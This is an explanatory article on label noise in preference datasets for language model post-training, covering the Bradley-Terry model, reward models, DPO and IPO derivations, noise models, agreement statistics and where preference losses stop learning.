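# Label noise in pairwise preference data and where a preference loss stops learning

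## How a model learns from pairs of completions

Label noise in pairwise preference data is error in the comparisons that developers use to train language models. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict tokens from a very large body of text. Developers then adjust it to give more useful answers, in a phase called post-training. Much of that adjustment relies on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two completions, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Some of these labels are wrong, and some pairs are so close that neither label means much. The effect of such a pair on the model depends on the loss function, the formula that turns the pair into a number for training to reduce.

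### Where the pairs come from

In the standard procedure, a model writes two completions for the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert gives a simple example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One completion attributes the color to Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other is a vague statement about light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator marks the first as chosen.

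Annotators often give more detail than the label retains. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one completion to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. Some early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers commonly reduce the rating to a single bit before training, so a strong preference and a slight one are recorded the same way. The label is also relative, since "chosen" means only that the annotator preferred that completion to the other one shown. Both may be correct, or both wrong.

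Many pairs now involve no human annotator. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. For open-ended prompts, another model often grades the completions. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, has about 64,000 prompts with four completions each, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 on four aspects such as truthfulness and helpfulness. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) turned those ratings into pairs for one of their baselines by taking completions with a perfect average as chosen and completions rated at least two points lower as rejected. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the developers of the open model Olmo 3 used no ratings for part of their data. They built 125,000 pairs by taking every chosen completion from a model with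 32 billion parameters and every rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. These labels rest on the presumption that the larger model's completion is better, so no judge has to compare the two.

### The Bradley-Terry model and reward models

To learn from pairs, a developer needs some assumption about how quality turns into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of a reward r, which may be any number, the formula becomes

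P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so pairs provide information only about differences in reward, not its absolute level.

The assumption is convenient but fairly strong, and Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The model gives each completion a single number, so it cannot represent circular preferences, in which judges tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Tsai and colleagues point out that this limit applies to both reward models and DPO in their standard forms.

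A reward model is a network that estimates r. The common way to build one is to take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single score once the network has read the whole completion. Training then looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. For one pair, this means reducing

−log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected),

which is the ordinary loss for a classifier with two classes. Developers usually make only one pass through the pairs, because a reward model overfits them easily.

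The classic way to train a language model with a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model generates new completions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards completions with high scores. A penalty keeps it close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from the start of this training. Without the penalty, the language model can drift into text that the reward model no longer scores accurately.

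### How DPO replaces the reward model

The RLHF recipe needs two trained networks and a good deal of sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective leads to a loss on the language model itself. Their method, DPO, starts from what the reinforcement learning stage tries to maximise:

(expected reward) − beta × KL(model, reference).

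KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and beta sets the price of moving away from the reference. This problem has an exact solution. Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives to completion y after prompt x. The best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y) / beta) / Z(x).

The best model multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. This follows because dividing the objective by −beta gives the KL divergence between the model and the distribution on the right, minus log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the model, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same.

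As a recipe for building a model the formula is of little use, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible completion. But it also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = beta × log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + beta × log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both completions of a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. The remaining part is called the implicit reward. It is beta times the log of the completion's probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference. DPO replaces the reward model's scores with the implicit rewards of the model being trained, and minimises the same classification loss.

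In theory, the substitution loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can reproduce any reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference model gives every completion nonzero probability. The theorem does not guarantee that training on a finite set of pairs will find the right function.

### The loss as a function of the margin

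For either method, let the margin m be the chosen completion's reward minus the rejected one's, as computed by the model in training. For a reward model that is the difference between its two scores. For DPO it is the difference between the two implicit rewards, with beta included:

m = beta × log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − beta × log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)].

A positive margin means that the model's rewards rank the pair as the label does. A negative margin means that they rank it the other way. (Anyone checking the algebra against the DPO paper should follow its main text, because the derivation of the gradient in the appendix has the two completions swapped inside the sigmoid.) The loss on a pair now depends on one number:

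L(m) = −log sigmoid(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

Its slope takes two steps. The derivative of log sigmoid(m) is sigmoid′(m) / sigmoid(m). Since sigmoid′(m) = sigmoid(m) × (1 − sigmoid(m)), the quotient is 1 − sigmoid(m), which equals sigmoid(−m). With the minus sign in front of the loss,

L′(m) = −sigmoid(−m).

The slope is negative everywhere, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. The size of the slope, sigmoid(−m), is the gradient weight, which lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair against its label by a wide margin, one half when the margin is zero, and close to 0 when the model ranks the pair as labelled by a wide margin.

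Training changes the model's parameters and moves the margin only through them, so the full gradient needs one more application of the chain rule. The reference is frozen, and its terms drop out:

gradient of L = −beta × sigmoid(−m) × [gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)].

The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, so a step of gradient descent raises the log-probability of the chosen completion relative to that of the rejected one. The gradient weight and the constant beta scale this pair's contribution to the update. The reference model does not appear in the bracketed term, so for given model parameters it affects the update only through the weight.

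The weight matters in practice. An older method, unlikelihood training, raises the log-probability of one completion and lowers that of the other without any such weight. When Rafailov and colleagues tried it on summaries of Reddit posts, the output soon collapsed into repetitions of the word "when". They attribute the collapse to unconstrained pressure on the rejected completions, which does not ease once the model has separated the pair. In DPO, the weight reduces that pressure. Any other loss that depends on a pair only through m keeps the same direction and changes the weight, so the weight alone determines where such a loss becomes flat.

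### One pair in numbers

This example uses the two explanations of the blue sky, partway through DPO training with beta = 0.1, the default in the original paper. A completion's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so even a sensible sentence has a large negative value. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Log-probability under reference | Log-probability under model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
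|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42.0 | −40.0 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −35.0 | −38.0 | −3.0 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. The loss is −log sigmoid(0.5), about 0.474, and the gradient weight is sigmoid(−0.5), about 0.378. Multiplying this weight by beta gives a factor of 0.038 in front of the direction. If the annotator had marked the vague answer as chosen, the same model would have a margin of −0.5, a loss of 0.974 and a gradient weight of 0.622.

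The margin is positive here even though the model still assigns a higher log-probability to the rejected completion (−38) than to the chosen one (−40). This is possible because a DPO margin measures how far the model has moved from the reference on a pair, not which completion the model is more likely to write.

The margin also doesn't determine where either probability ends up. If the chosen completion's log-probability had fallen from −42 to −45 and the rejected one's from −35 to −43, the log-ratios would be −3 and −8, and the margin would again be 0.5, with the same loss and the same weight. Lambert describes it as a known weakness of DPO that both completions can lose probability while the margin between them grows, with the lost probability going to text outside the pair.

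Beta scales the margin. With beta = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the log-ratios in the table would give a margin of 2.5 and a gradient weight of only 0.076. Margins from runs with different beta values are therefore not directly comparable.

At the first step of training, the model is still an exact copy of the reference, so both ratios are 1, both log-ratios are 0, and the margin is 0 for every pair, regardless of its label or the raw probabilities of its completions. Each pair therefore starts with a loss of log 2, about 0.693, and a gradient weight of one half. At this point, the DPO margin carries no information about whether a label is right, and any information it carries later comes from training on the labels themselves. A reward model's margins need not start at 0, because its new final layer can give the two completions different scores.

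The margin is one kind of reward gap, which is the chosen completion's score minus the rejected one's under any given scorer. The scorer might be a separate reward model, or GPT-4 rating completions on a five-point scale. A gap of two rating points and a margin of 0.5 are on unrelated scales. A finished scorer also gives the same gap throughout a run, while the margin changes as the model does. Some papers use "margin" for something else. The reward-model loss for Llama 2, for example, subtracts a "margin" inside the sigmoid to require a larger score difference where annotators had a stronger preference.

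### Where training on pairs stands in 2026

DPO is now usually one of several training stages. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe how the reward-model recipe of 2022 and 2023 gave way to open recipes in 2024 that put DPO between imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning, and how large-scale reinforcement learning became the main focus in 2025. Some new models still use DPO as a middle stage. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report from November, describes one pass of DPO between distillation from a larger model and reinforcement learning. OpenAI also offers DPO to customers through its API, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used to train GPT-4.1 mini. For image generators, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reviewed ten technical reports on leading systems and found that their reinforcement learning stage had settled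 on DPO combined with a second algorithm, GRPO. For language models, Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, rates DPO as "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model", on the grounds that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better results.

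## Flipped labels, near-ties and honest disagreement

Researchers use "noise" in preference data to mean at least three things. A flipped label marks the worse completion as chosen. A near-tie is a pair of almost equally good completions, where chance decides the label. Honest disagreement occurs when competent annotators choose differently because they value different things. Only a flipped label can be corrected to a right answer, but all three lower agreement between annotators and look alike in a dataset with one label per pair.

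### Three pairs

HH-RLHF is a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowd workers compared an AI assistant's replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) re-examined a sample of it and found a clear mistake. A user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks whether there are "any others" to recommend. The chosen reply praises board games and offers to invent one for the couple, while the rejected reply suggests dancing, a beach, a hike or cooking together. "Others" could mean other games or other activities, but the chosen reply names neither, so the label is wrong on both readings.

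*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), includes a near-tie from the same dataset. The user wants help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen reply asks what kind of running interests them, and the rejected reply asks what kind of program they want. Ten reward models gave the pair an average reward gap of 0.0027, while clearer pairs had gaps of several points. Reversing this label would not make it more correct. A near-tie can also be between two bad replies. Yeh and colleagues describe a conversation in which both replies help a user plan a burglary, and the original annotators had no "both are bad" option.

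*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates disagreement over values with a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply goes through the factors in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators could reasonably choose the long reply if they want thorough advice or the short one if they want a quick answer.

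Only the board-game pair has a right answer. If many careful judges compared each pair several times, nearly all of them would choose the same reply on the board-game pair, contradicting the recorded label. On the running pair, each judge would waver. On the necklace pair, each judge would choose consistently, but the judges would disagree with one another. A developer can still decide that the assistant should be brief and relabel the necklace pair to match, but they would be choosing whose taste counts rather than correcting an error.

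To tell the running pair from the necklace pair, analysts need repeated answers from the same person, or at least a rating of how strong each preference is. Most datasets have neither. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, analysts typically see only the prompt, the completions and the label.

Asking annotators the same question more than once can also show that an apparent clash of values is partly due to unstable answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research going back to the 1960s, when Converse found that many people gave almost random answers to the same political question asked months apart because they had no settled opinion. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a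 weak preference that is worth training on. They object to training on choices that depend on the wording of the question or the order of the options, or that come from annotators with no preference at all. In their analysis of human harmfulness ratings, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. That figure does not carry over directly to preference pairs, but it suggests that a split vote is weak evidence that annotators' values differ.

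### Formal models of noise

Theoretical work needs a rule for how wrong labels arise. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, define two. In their epsilon-mislabeled model, every correct label has the same probability epsilon of being reversed. In their omega-uncertain model, the true reward r* of each completion determines the odds:

P(label prefers A to B) = sigmoid((r*_A − r*_B) / omega).

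A larger omega brings every label closer to a coin toss. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, use both rules to simulate bad annotators and add a third annotator to represent an imperfect reward model. This annotator always picks the completion with the higher score, but each score contains a random error from a normal distribution.

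The rules differ in which pairs are most likely to be mislabeled. The table gives the chance, under each rule, that a label favors the worse completion for three sizes of the true reward gap.

| True reward gap | Uniform flips, epsilon = 0.2 | omega = 1 | omega = 3 | Normal error, standard deviation 1 per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 45% | 48% | 44% |
| 1 | 20% | 27% | 42% | 24% |
| 3 | 20% | 5% | 27% | 2% |

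Uniform flips are a suitable model for slips such as misclicks, which can happen on easy pairs as well as hard ones. The other rules concentrate errors on near-ties. None of these rules describes honest disagreement, because each assumes a single true reward that all annotators share.

With omega = 1, the omega-uncertain model is the Bradley-Terry model, so whether its labels count as noisy depends on how "clean" is defined. Gao and colleagues call a label noisy if it contradicts the ranking of a large reward model, which they treat as the truth. They tuned omega, which they call a temperature, to reach chosen noise rates. For summaries of Reddit posts, an omega of 0.9 gave 20% noise and 1.25 gave 25%. For Anthropic's helpfulness data, 0.75 gave 25% and 1.06 gave 30%. If that reward model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly would count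 as more than 20% noisy on the first task and more than 25% noisy on the second. The standard loss is still the right one for such labels, and they need no correction.

Real errors may depend on more than the reward gap. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, model annotation in two stages. The annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and then something external, such as a distraction, reverses the label with a probability specific to that pair. They estimate this probability by logistic regression on the completions' lengths, their probabilities under the language model and their implicit rewards. The features are averages and absolute differences over the pair, so they stay the same if the two completions swap places. The estimator can therefore learn that annotators make more mistakes on long texts, but not that they favor short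 ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) simulates a bias toward short completions by flipping labels according to length, and tests training methods on the resulting data.

Some definitions of noise cover more than labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) treats a dataset as a mixture of good and bad data. The bad part may include poor prompts and completions as well as unreliable labels, so its share of the dataset is not a flip rate.

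### What uniform flips do to a preference probability

Uniform flips are the easiest case to analyze. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, work out their effect on DPO in a theorem with a short proof. Let P be the true probability that annotators prefer A to B, and let every label then flip with probability epsilon. There are two ways to end up with a recorded preference for A. Either the annotator prefers A and the label survives, with probability P × (1 − epsilon), or the annotator prefers B and the label flips, with probability (1 − P) × epsilon. Adding these gives

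P_noisy = P × (1 − epsilon) + (1 − P) × epsilon = P + (1 − 2P) × epsilon.

The next step is to show that training leads the model to P_noisy. If the model assigns probability p to A winning, its expected loss on the pair is

−P_noisy × log p − (1 − P_noisy) × log(1 − p).

The derivative with respect to p is zero only at p = P_noisy, which is the minimum. With enough data and a flexible enough model, DPO therefore reproduces the noisy probability instead of the true one.

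If P = 0.8 and epsilon = 0.2, then P_noisy = 0.8 + (1 − 1.6) × 0.2 = 0.68. The log-odds, which equal the difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model, fall from log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 to log(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75. Flipping a fifth of the labels therefore removes almost half of the margin the model should have learned.

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula makes the pattern clearer:

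P_noisy − 1/2 = (1 − 2 × epsilon) × (P − 1/2).

Flips shrink every probability's distance from one half by the same factor, which is 0.6 in this example. As long as epsilon is below 50%, the factor is positive, so uniform noise weakens the preference between two completions but doesn't change which one wins more often. At exactly 50% the labels contain no information, and above 50% they reverse the preference.

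The loss of strength is also uneven, as these figures for epsilon = 0.2 show.

| True probability | Noisy probability | True log-odds | Noisy log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Uniform flips shrink the log-odds of strong preferences the most. Even a completion that every annotator prefers would have a noisy probability of only 0.8 and log-odds of 1.39. The omega-uncertain model instead divides all log-odds by omega, which keeps their proportions the same. A developer could undo this effect by rescaling the rewards, but no single rescaling undoes uniform flips.

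For the same reason, uniform flips can produce label probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8. Log-odds add under the Bradley-Terry model, so A should beat C with log-odds of 2.77, a probability of 0.94. After 20% of labels are flipped, the log-odds for A against B and for B against C fall to 0.75 each. These sum to 1.51, but the recorded labels for A against C have log-odds of only 1.18. No assignment of one reward to each completion fits all three comparisons. This conflict can arise in datasets with several completions per prompt, such as UltraFeedback, but not within a prompt that has only one pair.

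The guarantee about order also depends on every pair having the same flip probability. Xu and colleagues derive the same formula with a separate epsilon for each pair, which may exceed one half on some pairs. With P = 0.8 and a flip probability of 0.6, the recorded labels favor A only 44% of the time. If a fifth of the pairs in a dataset have that flip probability and the rest have a flip probability of 5%, the average noise rate is only 16%, but a model that fits the labels learns the wrong order on that fifth. The average noise rate is therefore weak evidence that the order is safe from reversal unless one also knows how the errors are spread across pairs.

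### What agreement between annotators can and cannot show

Many papers state that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy, often citing Gao and colleagues, whose survey of earlier work includes a range of 19% to 37% for human labels on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. According to *MindTailor* (2026), the original MT-Bench study found that two humans agreed 81% of the time without ties and 63% with ties. The 19% to 37% range therefore matches how often two people disagreed, which is different from the share of labels that are wrong.

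We can't tell from the disagreement rate alone whether annotators made mistakes, faced near-ties or held different values. Suppose every pair has a right answer and two annotators err independently with probability e. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has probability 2e(1 − e), so a disagreement rate of 19% corresponds to an error rate of about 11%. The same 19% could arise without any errors if 38% of the pairs were near-ties and each annotator chose at random on them, because the two would disagree on half of those pairs. It could also arise if annotators were evenly split over values on 38% of the pairs.

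Agreement also varies between projects. Wang and colleagues cite about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labelers. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators reached nearly 80% agreement on 300 randomly selected pairs. Some of this variation reflects the pairs and the instructions more than how careful the annotators were.

Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree, using the individual annotations from two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five each. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different completions, leaving out pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Even with this filter, which removes many near-ties, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Cohen's kappa, which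 is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Unclear prompts contributed to around a fifth in each. Errors in the completions, such as false statements that some annotators may have missed, contributed to 14% and 24% respectively. These causes are the researchers' own judgments, and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6), but the results are evidence against the view that most disagreement comes from carelessness. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who measures agreement on that version will overestimate it.

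### Estimates from relabeling and from models

A more direct way to find flipped labels is to have new people relabel the pairs. Yeh and colleagues asked three experienced members of their laboratory to relabel 160 pairs from HH-RLHF, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The annotators could also mark both completions as good or both as bad. By majority vote, they preferred the rejected completion in 25% of the pairs and judged both completions bad in another 25%. With only 160 pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way. The first figure also isn't purely a flip rate, because three people from one laboratory may value different things from the original crowd workers.

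Among the pairs with low agreement, they attributed 37% to annotators' differing thresholds, 29% to differing criteria, 28% to subjective questions and 2% to plain mislabeling. This suggests that a developer will find few flipped labels among the pairs that divide annotators. When a label is blatantly wrong, like the board-game label, fresh annotators tend to agree with each other and disagree with the dataset.

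Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, used GPT-4 instead of new annotators and had it judge each HH-RLHF pair four times. They called a pair "opposite" if at least three judgments went against the original label and "vague" if the judgments split two against two. Trying to separate flips from near-ties is sensible, but four judgments are too few. If GPT-4 chose at random on a pair, it would split evenly 37.5% of the time. It would contradict the label at least three times in 31% of cases, and the near-tie would be classed as a flipped label. The procedure also found pairs with two identical completions, for which no label could be meaningful.

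Other estimates come from models trained on the labels. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and found that their average reward gap was negative for about 25% of the training pairs. Im and Li cite this result and the relabeling by Yeh and colleagues as evidence of more than 25% noise. The similar estimates are suggestive, but the two methods may not pick out the same pairs.

Pan, Yang and colleagues report a much wider range in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions.

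| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 39.0% |
| SHP | Humans | 47.8% |

These figures need care because Pan and colleagues model each completion on its own, not in pairs. Their count for HH-RLHF is about twice the number of pairs in its training set, which suggests that each completion received its own label. But the labels are relative, so a good completion can lose to a better one. A classifier that sees one completion at a time can't account for this and will contradict many correct labels. The low figures may instead understate the noise. If the judge behind UltraFeedback consistently overrated a certain style, the classifier would learn the same bias and fail to flag those errors.

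### Labels from AI judges

Asking an AI judge the same question many times shows how often its verdict changes. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare 29 pairs of completions 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict on that pair. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but about a quarter of the pairs had rates above 20%, which is roughly what we would expect from a mixture of clear pairs and near-ties. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched completions, so the rate is likely to be lower on ordinary data, and newer judges may do better. The two judges agreed on 76% of the pairs.

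Ties account for much of such disagreement between judges. *MindTailor*, which compares replies written for emotional support, reports that three AI judges, compared two at a time, agreed on 66% to 76% of verdicts when a tie counted as a separate answer. On pairs of replies where neither judge reported a tie, agreement rose to between 82% and 91%.

AI judges can agree with each other often and still be inaccurate, because they can share a bias. In *TaP*, AI judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for human annotators. They also matched human labels in up to 90% of cases, which is reassuring for that dataset. But *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges whose verdicts are almost perfectly repeatable but depend heavily on which completion comes first. Two judges that always picked the first completion would agree every time, yet if the order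 were random, half of their labels on clear pairs would be wrong.

Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertisements in chatbot replies, had eight AI judges choose between two versions or declare a tie. Pairs of judges agreed on 69% to 73% of items. A majority vote of all eight still predicted human labels less well than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences for the task.

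## Flat regions and stationary points of a preference loss

The gradient from a pair is a weight times the difference between the two completions' log-probability gradients. Learning on the pair stops when either factor shrinks to zero. It also stops, in effect, when the gradients from other pairs cancel this one. "The loss is flat" could describe any of these three cases, which have different causes.

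| How learning stops | What becomes zero | Where the cause lies |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation at a large positive margin | The gradient weight, gradually or beyond a threshold | One pair |
| A finite target margin | The slope, at exactly one margin | One pair |
| Opposing labels that cancel | The sum of several pairs' pushes | The whole dataset |
| Flatness at large negative margins | The gradient weight | One pair |
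| Near-identical completions | The direction | One pair |

Cancellation is the only one of these causes of stalled learning that a developer can't detect by looking at a single pair under the current model. Saturation and flatness at negative margins create flat regions, where a small change in the margin leaves the push close to zero. A target margin is a stationary point, where the push is zero but grows on both sides, so a margin that drifts away tends to return.

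### Gradient weights of four losses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that many preference losses are functions of the same margin m. It constructs them by inserting the DPO margin into standard losses for two-class classification. The table compares three of these losses with the sigmoid loss, which Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. A pair pushes its margin up where the entry is positive and down where it is negative.

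| Loss | Formula | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Hinge (SLiC), threshold 1 | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO), target 1/2 | (m − 1/2)² | 9 | 1 | −7 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^m) | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 |

Comparing entries within a row is more meaningful than comparing them between rows. Multiplying a loss by a constant scales every entry in its row, but Adam, the usual optimizer, largely cancels such constants by rescaling each step to the recent size of the gradients. The ratio between a row's entries for a pair at −4 and a pair at 4 matters because it determines which pair dominates a shared update.

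The logistic loss gives a pair less weight as its margin m grows, but the weight never reaches zero. At large positive margins the weight is roughly e^(−m), so if a pair's margin changed only through that pair's own gradient, each further unit of margin would take about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) solve this case exactly in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* and find that the margin grows without limit, with the logarithm of training time.

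The experiments in *Margin Dynamics* also show that a margin can keep moving in a flat region. In a DPO run on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the margin before multiplication by beta reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps. With beta = 0.1, that is m = 154, where the logistic weight is about 10^(−67). A pair's own gradient cannot have moved its margin anywhere near that far. Updates from other pairs probably caused most of the increase, since all pairs share the same parameters. Xu and colleagues attribute the imperfect fit of their formula partly to interference between pairs.

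The hinge loss saturates abruptly. It comes from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, who applied it to raw log-probabilities without a reference model:

max(0, delta − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)).

The original version sets delta to 1, so its hinge term goes flat once the chosen completion is 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. A second term raises the probability of a target text, and the model keeps learning from that term after the hinge has gone flat. The version in the table, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes as a later refinement, measures both probabilities against the reference model. With the same threshold of 1 and beta = 0.1, this version goes flat only when the ratio of the two probabilities reaches e^10, or about 22,000, times its value under the reference model.

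Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, trained with a hinge on the average log-probability per token. The share of pairs beyond the hinge's threshold, where the gradient is zero, rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400. Their models did about as well as models trained with SimPO, a similar method that uses a logistic loss. When the researchers raised the threshold too far, more pairs stayed active and performance fell.

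Wu and colleagues call this data filtering, but it does not target bad labels. Their threshold is never negative, so it filters out only pairs that the model already ranks as labelled. Every pair that the model ranks against its label keeps full weight, and so do pairs just short of the threshold. The researchers also propose a variant, RePO++, that restores the logistic weighting among the active pairs.

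### Why IPO gives the margin a finite target

IPO, short for identity preference optimization, was a response to what DPO does with preferences that look certain. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss perfectly. If a share alpha of annotators prefers the chosen completion, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then

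π*(chosen) / π*(rejected) = [π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected)] × [alpha / (1 − alpha)]^(1/beta).

With alpha = 0.8 and beta = 0.1, the last factor is 4^10, or about a million. As alpha approaches 1, the factor goes to infinity for any beta, so for a unanimous preference the penalty for leaving the reference model has no effect on the solution.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the normal situation in practice. People may prefer one completion 80% of the time, but a dataset with one label per pair records that preference as 100%. Fully minimising the DPO loss then drives the rejected completion's probability to zero. The paper suggests that RLHF with a separate reward model suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from fitting the infinite reward gap that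 a 100% preference implies. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, although stopping training early helps.

IPO addresses this by changing what training maximises. In the general formulation that covers both methods, DPO maximises the expected log-odds of winning a comparison, minus beta times the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, so IPO replaces them with the probability of winning. Because that probability cannot exceed 1, the KL penalty always has an effect.

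A case with only two possible completions shows where the target comes from. Suppose A always beats B, the reference model is uniform, and opponents are sampled uniformly. Against a random opponent, A wins with probability 3/4 (always against B, half the time against another A), and B wins with probability 1/4. The best model then has log-odds of (3/4 − 1/4) / beta = 1 / (2 × beta) in favour of A. It writes A 62% of the time with beta = 1 and 99.3% of the time with beta = 0.1. The margin m is beta times the log-odds, so it equals 1/2 in both cases.

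The same number appears in the loss for real data. Let h be the margin before multiplication by beta. Azar and colleagues use every label twice, once in each order. In the recorded order the label is 1 and the target for h is 1/beta, while in the reversed order the label is 0 and the target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

½ × [(h − 1/beta)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2 × beta))² + a constant,

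so the minimum lies halfway between the two targets, again at m = 1/2. (Tang and colleagues write the loss with a target of 1, which amounts to measuring beta in different units.)

The original paper's evidence comes from toy problems. One has three possible completions and one label for each pair, with all labels consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on the winner for every value of beta tested, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when beta was large. *Margin Dynamics* later found the same contrast in language models. With beta = 0.1, the predicted IPO target for h is 5. The measured IPO margin oscillated around that value, while the DPO margin grew into the hundreds or higher.

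Rho (2025) describes a drawback of finite targets in *Margin Adaptive DPO*: every pair gets the same target, whether annotators found the choice obvious or could barely decide. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a margin of 1/2 corresponds to a preference of 62%, which is too low for a correct answer against nonsense and too high for the two replies about a running routine. However, *Cal-DPO* (2024) points out that neither the squared loss nor the hinge requires preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

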